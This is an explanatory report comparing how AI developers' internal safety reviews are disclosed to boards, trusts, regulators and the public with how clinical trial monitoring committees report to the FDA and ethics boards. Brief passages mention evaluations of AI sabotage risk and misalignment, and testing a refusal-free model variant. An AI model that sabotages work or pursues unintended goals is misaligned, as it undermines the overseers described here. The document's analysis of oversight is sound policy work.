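# Who outside an AI developer's safety review learns what it concluded

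## What is an internal safety review, and who counts as an outside recipient?

In an internal safety review, an AI developer's own staff and executives judge how dangerous a new model is and decide whether to continue training it, let employees use it, or release it to customers. The companies that run such reviews are frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Laws that regulate these firms define them more exactly, by the computing power used to train a model and, for "large" developers, by revenue.

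The reviews grew out of voluntary policies, the first of which Anthropic published in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. They also note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists accountability as a shared feature, meaning that the companies intend to set up both internal and external oversight. That intention leaves many details open, including who outside the review learns what it concluded.

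### From tests to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These are helping with biological and chemical weapons, conducting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

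Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an attacker could extract after getting around the refusals. For each test, a score fixed in advance indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

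The results go into a Capabilities Report, which staff submit to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a second report, the Safeguards Report, must describe how the harm could happen, which safeguard blocks each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing, or different safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions afterwards, and the board can reverse them.

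That document dates from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to satisfy Californian and European law, still refers readers to the 2025 text for how the company governs deployment. It adds a requirement that staff write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the same idea to training. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

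Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead produces a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its released models and some internal ones. Specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide what to do next. The report must include an overall judgment of risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify that risk.

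Both companies may ask outside experts for advice before the chief executive decides, but neither policy ordinarily requires anyone else's agreement.

### Three things that can leave the building

Test results include scores, transcripts, and the findings of laboratory studies. The review conclusion is the judgment that reviewers reach from those results, together with their reasoning and any dissents. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong.

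Test results reveal less about a safety review's conclusion than they did when models failed most tests of dangerous capabilities outright. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Someone with only the scores could not have worked out which way that judgment would go. The conclusion also depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that it had, because staff could not show that it had not. Another company could conclude the opposite from the same scores.

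Scores can also mislead without commentary. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Staff had noted the gap in an internal report, and the company thought the resulting error was probably small. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had no reason to discount them.

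A developer can announce a review's conclusion before it publishes the detailed results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had decided the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long public document of test results that accompanies the model, is dated 3 September. The most important information in August was the label, because under the 2025 framework a Critical finding commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

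Dissent is the part of a review most likely to go unreported. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the group's final decisions when needed, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but doesn't mention minority views. Anthropic does better because the board receives the internal feedback on a Risk Report along with the report, so a colleague's written objection can reach the directors. Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to publishing that feedback.

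Incident reports are separate from safety reviews. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff detect an event, investigate it and check whether any law requires the company to report it. SB 53, the Californian law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, lists the kinds of event that count as a "critical safety incident". A review can reach an alarming conclusion about a model that has never harmed anyone, and a rule that applies only after an incident would not cover that conclusion.

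### Degrees of outside

In this report, an outside recipient is any person or body that learns the review's conclusion but is neither a reviewer nor one of the executives who decide.

The company's own board of directors is the closest outside recipient. Its members can overrule the chief executive, but they also answer for the company's commercial success. Some companies also have slightly more distant bodies, which their founders or owners built into the company's structure to hold it to a public purpose. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Public authorities are further away and include regulators, state attorneys general and government testing institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. The public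 is the most distant recipient. Its members can say whatever they like about what they read, but they usually see a redacted version.

Some readers fall between these positions. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, most of whom had no part in the decision, though they all work for the people who made it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, under protocols that cover disputes and publication. The four are independent, but they work on OpenAI's premises and on terms agreed with OpenAI. The extent of their access is already disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee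 level" access and that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

An outside body can also be closely involved with a model without receiving the review's conclusion. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has sections on the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluations next to the company's. An institute that tests a model supplies evidence to the review but may not learn what the review concluded from it.

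### Five questions for any channel

Knowing that a company "shares its safety findings with" some body settles very little. Five questions get at what the arrangement amounts to.

1. **What does the developer pass on?** It could be scores, the conclusion, the full reasoning with dissents, or a summary of any of these.
2. **Does it arrive before or after the decision?** A recipient who hears beforehand can still change the outcome. Afterwards, someone has to undo a choice that the company has already made and perhaps announced.
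3. **What triggers it?** A calendar date or a product launch is hard to dodge. A trigger that depends on the company's own judgment, for instance that a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last, is softer.
4. **Who writes it?** In most cases the developer does. Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they also pointed out that the company decides what to redact and is in effect "grading its own homework".
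5. **What may the recipient do or say with it?** Powers range from halting a release to nothing at all, and some recipients owe the company confidentiality.

Suppose, for example, that a developer's review concludes that a new model gives people with basic scientific training serious help in making a known biological weapon, but that the safeguards are good enough for release. Suppose also that two of the seven reviewers thought the safeguards needed another month of testing, and that nobody has misused the model.

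The finding contains two claims. The first, that the model gives serious help, rests mostly on the test results, and another laboratory could check it by repeating the tests. The second, that the safeguards suffice, is a judgment about attackers who have not yet tried and about how much risk is tolerable. The reviewers disagreed about this claim.

In OpenAI's terms this would be a High finding for biology, and the public would hear of it through a system card. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of testing, the results in each category, its reasoning for the decision and, for a model above the High threshold, information about safeguards, all subject to redaction. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows that pattern, with biological capability and safeguards in separate sections. The public therefore does fairly well on the first question, because it gets both claims and some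 of the reasoning, though OpenAI has not promised to mention the two dissenters. The card comes out after the company has decided to release the model. A "major deployment" triggers the card, so a model kept for in-house use might never get one. OpenAI writes the card, and readers can criticise it or switch to another company's products.

The board committee can demand any report it wants, and the board can reverse the release. But the framework doesn't require the executives to bring this finding to the directors at any point, so whether the directors hear about the split may depend on whether they think to ask.

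At Anthropic the third question would matter more. Anthropic would publish a system card with the model, but its fuller explanation of why the benefits justify the risk belongs in the Risk Report. If Anthropic had already analysed the biological risks of a comparably capable model, that explanation could wait for the next scheduled report, as much as six months away. An agency that receives only incident reports would learn nothing from either company, because no incident has occurred.

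### Why clinical trials are the comparison

Drug trials face a similar problem. The sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial, often stands to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result. Evidence of harm builds up before outsiders can see it, and someone has to judge whether to continue. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who can see during the trial which patients received the drug and who advise the sponsor. Safety findings reach the regulator and the ethics boards through established channels.

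The comparison is weakest on the committee's independence. In a trial with a monitoring committee, outsiders judge the results as they accumulate, but AI review groups usually consist of staff. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them, and Anthropic's own specialists draft its Risk Reports. At an AI developer, the outside recipient may be the first person not employed by the company to read the conclusion.

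## How do a trial monitoring committee's findings reach regulators and ethics boards?

A data monitoring committee ordinarily reports only to the trial's sponsor. If a finding is serious enough, the sponsor tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the doctors running the trial, who tell their ethics boards. An ethics board, which American law calls an institutional review board, approves research on people and can withdraw its approval. Regulators and ethics boards therefore hear about dangers while a trial is still running, but mostly through the sponsor, a company with a stake in the trial's success.

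### The committee and its meetings

In 1967 advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended formal committees to watch a trial's results as they came in. They thought the people who design and run a trial might not be fully objective about early signs of trouble. The FDA describes how such committees now work in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), which is still its final guidance. A committee can have as few as three members. Most are clinicians, and at least one is a biostatistician.

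The sponsor usually picks the committee's members, defines their task and pays them. The FDA advises sponsors to avoid people who have other financial ties to them, who treat patients in the trial, or who already hold strong views about the drug. But it concedes that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent".

Most trials have no monitoring committee. Federal rules require one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. The FDA recommends one for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, and suggests considering one when a trial is large and long, or when its patients are frail. In other trials, the sponsor monitors safety without a formal committee. The comparison with AI is therefore with riskier medical research.

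Committee meetings often have an open session and a closed session. Company representatives can attend the open session, where members discuss recruitment, dropouts and the total number of medical problems across the trial. In the closed session, the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis look at separate results for the group taking the drug and the group taking a placebo or an older treatment.

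Most often the committee then advises the sponsor to continue the trial unchanged. It can also recommend a lower dose, a pause in enrolment, a new warning to participants or an end to the trial. The sponsor decides whether to follow that advice, and the FDA says it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor what to decide. But the FDA can stop a trial itself with an order called a clinical hold.

### From advice to a safety report

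The FDA's guidance is only advice, but some of the regulations behind it are binding. The main one for drugs is 21 CFR 312.32, which the government publishes online as the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. "IND" stands for investigational new drug application, the filing under which a company tests an unapproved drug on people. The sponsor must promptly investigate all the safety information it receives, including what it hears from the committee. It must send an urgent report if a medical problem meets three conditions:

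- **Serious.** The problem causes death, hospitalisation, lasting disability or something comparably grave.
- **Unexpected.** The investigator brochure, the document that tells the trial's doctors about known risks, doesn't list the problem, or lists only a milder or vaguer form of it.
- **Suspected.** There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused the problem.

A single case can satisfy the last condition if the problem is rare and doctors know that drugs often cause it, as with the skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome. One heart attack in an elderly patient is not enough, because elderly people also have heart attacks without taking the drug. For common problems like this, the regulation accepts a comparison showing that they happen more often in the drug group than in a control group. In many trials, only the committee and its statistician can make that comparison.

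Once the sponsor determines that a finding qualifies, it has 15 calendar days to notify the FDA and every participating investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at each site. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, it must notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information.

The investigators then inform their ethics boards, under 21 CFR 312.66. A large trial may have dozens of boards, each responsible for one site, and they generally don't see results broken down by treatment arm. WCG, an ethics review company, notes that the FDA treats the events in these urgent reports as "unanticipated problems", which ethics boards must be told about under a separate rule. The sponsor can also arrange to write to the boards directly, which the FDA thinks may work better when one central board covers many sites.

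Under 21 CFR 812.150, the sponsor of a medical device trial must itself send every reviewing ethics board the results of its evaluation of an unanticipated harmful effect within ten working days of first hearing about the effect. The FDA restates that deadline in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of its older guidance. The device deadline is harder to delay than the 15-day deadline for drugs, which starts only once the sponsor has reached a conclusion about the problem.

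European regulators give the sponsor's judgment less weight than the FDA does. Ball, in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, explains that they want a report of every individual case in which either the sponsor or the investigator suspects the drug. They worry that a sponsor might miss a pattern they could have caught. The FDA wants a report only when the sponsor sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, partly because it had been receiving many uninformative reports. Ball favours the American approach and wants other regulators to adopt its emphasis on pooled analysis.

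### A worked example

Suppose a company tests an arthritis drug on 8,000 people over 60, half of whom take a placebo. The trial is designed to measure joint damage. If it were designed to measure heart attacks, the company would ordinarily report them as the trial's protocol specified, and the urgent reporting rule would not normally apply. Based on earlier studies, the company expects about 60 heart attacks in the first 18 months even if the drug is harmless, and the doctors report 66.

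That total looks unremarkable, since chance alone would produce 66 or more about one time in four. The sponsor doesn't know who took the drug, so it has no reason to act. The committee's statistician can split the total by arm:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Heart attacks | 44 | 22 |
| Share of patients | 1.1% | 0.55% |

Patients on the drug are having heart attacks at twice the rate of the other patients, or 22 extra heart attacks. If the drug had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in only about one trial in 100. The committee should discount that figure somewhat, because it checks many kinds of medical problem at several meetings, and each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. The FDA makes the same point about repeated checks, but it also says that stopping a trial early should usually require less proof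 of harm than of benefit.

Suppose that on 1 March the committee advises the sponsor to exclude people with a history of heart disease and to warn everyone already enrolled. It sends its reasoning and only the figures the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor investigates, concludes on 22 March that the drug may well be responsible, and finds no mention of heart attacks in the investigator brochure. The 15-day limit then falls on 6 April, 36 days after the committee gave its advice. If the trial runs at 120 hospitals, 120 investigators receive the report, and each has an ethics board to inform. Some of the heart attacks may also fall under the seven-day rule, which leaves the sponsor less time to investigate.

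If the sponsor decides that the excess of heart attacks is due to chance and rejects the committee's advice, the regulation doesn't require an urgent report, because the sponsor sees no evidence that the drug caused them. The FDA recommends, but doesn't require, that sponsors pass on all of a committee's safety-related recommendations anyway.

A sponsor that accepts the committee's advice can withhold much less. It has to submit any resulting changes to the trial's protocol to the FDA, and the ethics boards have to review them. If it ends the trial over safety, it has to tell the FDA promptly. Disclosure is therefore weakest when the committee and the sponsor disagree, which is also when an outsider would most want to hear about it.

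### Minutes, records and direct contact

The FDA recommends that committees keep their minutes in two parts. The open part covers matters the sponsor is allowed to know about. The closed part summarises the discussion of results for each trial arm and gives the reasons for the committee's advice, and it generally stays with the members until the trial ends. After each meeting the committee sends the sponsor a short written report, which can be a single sentence advising that the study continue as designed. The sponsor can pass relevant parts of that report to the investigators, who should forward them to the ethics boards as appropriate.

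The agency had proposed a stricter system in an earlier draft, *On the Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2001). By 2006 it had given sponsors more discretion on several points.

| | 2001 draft | 2006 final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Committee records | Sponsor should submit all of them, including confidential reports, with the final study report | FDA may request copies after the study ends |
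| Harm visible only by comparing arms, behind advice to change the trial | Always counts as serious and unexpected, so the sponsor must report it | May count, and the sponsor must investigate and decide |
| Other safety advice | Sponsor should notify the FDA and ethics boards | Sponsor should inform the FDA |
| Committee reporting directly to the FDA | Possible if sponsor and committee agree, though rarely expected | Absent from the section on reporting |

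The change to the records matters most when a sponsor has overruled its committee. If sponsors had to file everything, a company would know that the FDA could eventually compare the closed minutes with its decision. Under the 2006 guidance, the FDA has to ask for the minutes first. In either version, they would normally reach the FDA too late to protect the patients in that trial.

The FDA can still contact a committee during a trial, though it expects to do so rarely. For example, if it is considering whether to approve a drug with a worrying side effect while a second trial of the drug is under way, it could ask the sponsor to arrange a meeting to make sure the second trial's committee knows about the side effect. In a talk about the committee guidance, an FDA speaker said that interim data used to support an application to the agency had in some cases come directly from a committee, to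 keep the sponsor from seeing results that could bias the trial.

The FDA's 2024 draft keeps the basic reporting route and repeats the advice that sponsors report every safety-related recommendation, whether or not the harm counts as serious. It says more about who should look for harm. A monitoring committee weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so it may wait for stronger evidence before raising a concern than the reporting rule requires. A finding can warrant a report to the regulator even when the trial should continue. For this reason, the FDA describes a separate group that would review safety data from all of a drug's trials, without seeing whether the drug works, and advise the sponsor when to file a report. In some cases, the committee can also do this job.

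As of July 2026 the FDA still listed the 2024 text as a draft, so the 2006 guidance remains in effect. In December 2025 the agency finalised separate guidance on sponsors' safety reports (FDA, 2025). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the new version relies less on revealing who took which treatment. The NIH has also asked for public comment on an update to its monitoring policy, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

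### Why interim results stay secret

The sponsor is one of the main parties not shown a trial's results by arm. The FDA gives several reasons for restricting these results to the monitoring committee and its statisticians.

If doctors learned that the drug arm was doing badly, they might stop enrolling patients or watch the enrolled ones differently, and patients might drop out. The final comparison would then partly reflect what people had heard about the drug. The FDA worries about this even when only one company employee knows the results, since that person could reveal them through a facial expression.

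A sponsor also sometimes has good reason to change a trial halfway through. For example, another company's study might suggest that strokes are a better measure of success than deaths. A sponsor that hasn't seen its own interim results can make the switch honestly. But if it knows that its drug is doing well on strokes and badly on deaths, nobody can tell whether the switch was honest, and no statistical correction can fix the problem. FDA staff generally avoid seeing the interim results too, because they have to judge requests for these changes.

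Interim results can move a company's share price, and the FDA noted in the 2001 draft that a sponsor faces less pressure to disclose them early if it hasn't seen them. Early results are also unreliable, and an ineffective drug can easily look good at one of several early checks.

The FDA allows exceptions. When it expects severe side effects, for example, a sponsor may need to follow the safety results by arm to protect patients, despite the risk to the trial.

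These reasons mostly don't apply to AI. People can distort what a trial measures if they learn the answer too early, but a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge stays the same whether or not a regulator has read it. AI developers have other reasons for discretion, since details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker and a published test question can end up in a later model's training data. Those are good reasons to keep some details from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep a review's conclusion from a regulator that can hold it in confidence.

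The two fields also differ in who can't see the evidence. In a trial with a well-insulated committee, the committee knows things that the sponsor's executives don't, so the executives can't shape the evidence as it comes in. At an AI developer, the executives can see all the evidence, and outsiders see only what the executives release.

Even in trials, a monitoring committee's figures are kept more secret than its advice. The FDA suggests that sponsors tell ethics boards when a committee has met, even if it found no problem and recommended no change. An AI developer could, at little risk, tell a regulator that a review had taken place and what it had decided, without giving the test details. OpenAI voluntarily gave the public roughly this kind of notice in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

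### The AstraZeneca dispute

In March 2021 a monitoring board's disagreement with AstraZeneca, which was sponsoring a trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, became public within a day. The federally funded trial had about 32,000 participants, mostly in the United States. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, had set up the board, which was also monitoring other companies' Covid-19 vaccine trials.

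On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing illness with symptoms, based on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring board had seen more recent cases, and it wrote the same day to the company, to NIAID and to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal agency funding the trial. In the letter, which *The Washington Post* obtained, the board called the company's data outdated and potentially misleading. It put efficacy at 69 to 74% and accused AstraZeneca of choosing the most favourable figure over the most complete one.

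Shortly after midnight NIAID published a statement that disclosed the board's concern but not its numbers, and urged AstraZeneca to work with the board on an accurate efficacy figure. The company replied that it had published a planned interim analysis and promised an update within 48 hours. On 25 March it announced 76%, based on 190 cases. In September Falsey and colleagues published the trial's results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reporting 74%.

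The correction was small. Every efficacy figure in dispute was well above the FDA's 50% minimum for a Covid-19 vaccine, and the argument was not about safety. Critics of NIAID thought a public rebuke was out of proportion. Boards and sponsors normally settle such disagreements in private, and several European countries had only just resumed using the vaccine after pausing it over reports of blood clots. A few days of private argument might have produced the same correction without giving people another reason to distrust the vaccine. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, told the news site STAT that if the institute had stayed silent, people could have accused it of a cover-up.

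I think the critics have a point about the manner, but AstraZeneca did publish a more complete figure within three days.

The board's letter reached federal agencies so quickly because one of them had set up the board and another was paying for the trial. If AstraZeneca had appointed its own committee and paid for the trial itself, the objection would ordinarily have gone only to AstraZeneca. The FDA would probably have discovered the difference when it reviewed the full data, but until then the public would have had only the company's 79% figure.

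## What do Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn, and when?

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn a safety review's conclusions after the chief executive has acted on them. They receive the report and the objections colleagues raised. The trust can then order an outside review or, more slowly, change who sits on the board. By August 2026, the trustees had not ordered an outside review.

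The rules come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. On 2 December 2026, the company listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

### What arrives after the decision

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on a Risk Report after receiving criticism of it from colleagues and, usually, comments from trusted outsiders. The policy then requires Anthropic to "promptly" send the board and the trust the decision, the report and the internal feedback, though Anthropic has set no deadline in days.

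The feedback may be the most useful part, because drafters can revise a report in response to criticism and the finished version may show no sign that anyone objected. A director who has the comments can see what changed and what didn't. But the list of what the company must pass on doesn't include the outsiders' comments, so if an invited biologist told the chief executive that the safeguards were too weak, nobody would have to tell the directors.

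A Risk Report describes the company on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes these reports. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also do so within 30 days of concluding that an in-house model poses much greater risks than before from automated research or from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The duty to notify the board and the trust applies only to Risk Reports, so the directors could in principle first see one of these separate analyses on the same day as the public.

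Briefings can fill some of the gap. Anthropic has promised to brief the trust "regularly" on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, including its plans. These briefings are the only routine way trustees might hear about a concern before a decision is made. Anthropic chooses how often to hold them and what they cover.

Anthropic has a separate process for complaints that it has broken its own policy. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to at least one director. The company must update the board every quarter on all such complaints, including those it could not substantiate, and promptly tell it about any substantiated breach with a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic added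 more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and it published the new rules in March. The trust does not appear in any of these rules, so a trustee would have to hear about a breach from a director or in a briefing.

| Recipient | What Anthropic must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Board and trust | Decision, Risk Report and internal feedback | Promptly after executives approve the report |
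| Board | Updates on complaints of noncompliance | Quarterly, or promptly for serious breaches |
| Trust | Briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risk | "Regularly" |
| External reviewer, if there is one | Report with only legally necessary cuts | Within a week of the board and trust |
| At least 200 employees | Unredacted report | No deadline |
| Other staff with regular clearance | Report with minimal cuts | No deadline |
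| Public | Redacted report | Every three to six months |

### The argument about rivals

The board and the trust get a vote when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a company's model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. Suppose a new Anthropic model could seriously help a team trying to build a biological weapon, and two competitors already sell models that would help just as much. If Anthropic withheld its model, the team could use one of the others, so releasing it adds only a little risk, even if the total risk is high.

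Each of the three companies can apply this reasoning to the other two, and then none of them holds back. When this reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the executives' approval. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how far the comparison influenced its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

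This is the closest the trustees come to a veto, and it is narrower than the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release. Anthropic's executives also have a lot of control over whether it applies, because they oversee the risk assessment. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need to mention rivals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated all four of its categories of catastrophic risk as low or very low, so the ordinary procedure applied and the executives could decide alone.

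### What the trustees can do

The trustees elect members of the board but can't reverse a release themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, then wait for those directors to act.

*Longitudinal review*, from an anonymous and strongly critical website, lists several limits on this power. Directors whom the trust elects still owe duties to stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law mostly allows the boards of such companies to pursue a public purpose rather than requiring them to. A supermajority of shareholders may also be able to rewrite key rules. The source is weak, and the legal discretion helps as well as hurts, because a director could use it to defend holding back a profitable but dangerous model. The supermajority is the more serious problem, because trustees who expected shareholders to rewrite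 the rules might avoid a confrontation. The shareholders are also about to change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in October that the company had filed its S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public.

Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust more direct powers on 29 April 2026. Trustees can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the company must carry it out, publicly or privately. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust must approve the choice. The trustees also comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year.

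The board must approve changes to the policy, while the trust is only consulted. This may be the directors' strongest influence on what a review concludes, because the policy contains the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company concluded that its models might give such actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence could have led it to conclude that the models met the threshold.

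In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable scenario to prioritize but worries about looking only at that one. Mowshowitz objects more to changing the rules at all when a model is close to breaking them. He expects any frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it, and thinks companies should make real sacrifices to avoid doing that. A board that approves policy changes is well placed to insist on this because it learns of a new threshold before the company applies it.

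### The rules for outside reviewers

Without a request from the trust, Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to reach that threshold. Anthropic's models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Or the company might observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if researchers would ordinarily increase the effective scale of AI ninefold in a year, they would need to increase it about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's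 productivity would not necessarily be enough. Williams and Freund called this a very high bar.

A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers unable to judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each determine that a report meets this definition. But the company decides whether a model is highly capable.

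Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the evidence and the reasoning, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also say whether the redactions are justified, without revealing the redacted text. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

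On this timetable, the directors can receive the reviewers' opinion 37 days after they receive the report. Anthropic is trying to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

Anthropic can redact the public version of the report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting trade secrets or people's privacy, and keeping dangerous information from attackers. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to justify each one briefly. The July update also reduced the number of employees entitled to the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 people. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company. The change weakens a safeguard, though, because Anthropic counts on employees who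 have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much.

### The February report and the survey of 16 employees

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the current policy existed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

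METR then examined the section of the February Risk Report on automated research. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer very informative, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Five people initially chose another answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

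METR found several problems with the survey, which it set out in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

- An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
- Staff followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the results in one direction.
- A heading in the survey referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could also have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.
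- One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

METR also disagreed with the argument's logic. If AI ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Showing that a model can't fully automate research therefore doesn't show that the danger is small.

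Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Nobody can have that evidence from use when deciding whether to release a model.

The directors and trustees would have had trouble finding the missing answer. They receive the report and colleagues' comments on it, but the policy doesn't entitle them to the raw results of a staff survey. Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers in the model's system card, so a careful director could have asked about those. METR learned only through its correspondence with the company that one person had never answered.

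The review was also slow. METR received the supporting evidence on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and published on 8 May, nine weeks after it started. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR published two versions of its review, one assessing the original text and one assuming Anthropic would correct the miscount, and recommended that people read the first (METR, 2026).

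Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR nonetheless wanted future agreements to let the company only redact sensitive details. The arrangement was a pilot, with looser terms than a full review under the policy would have.

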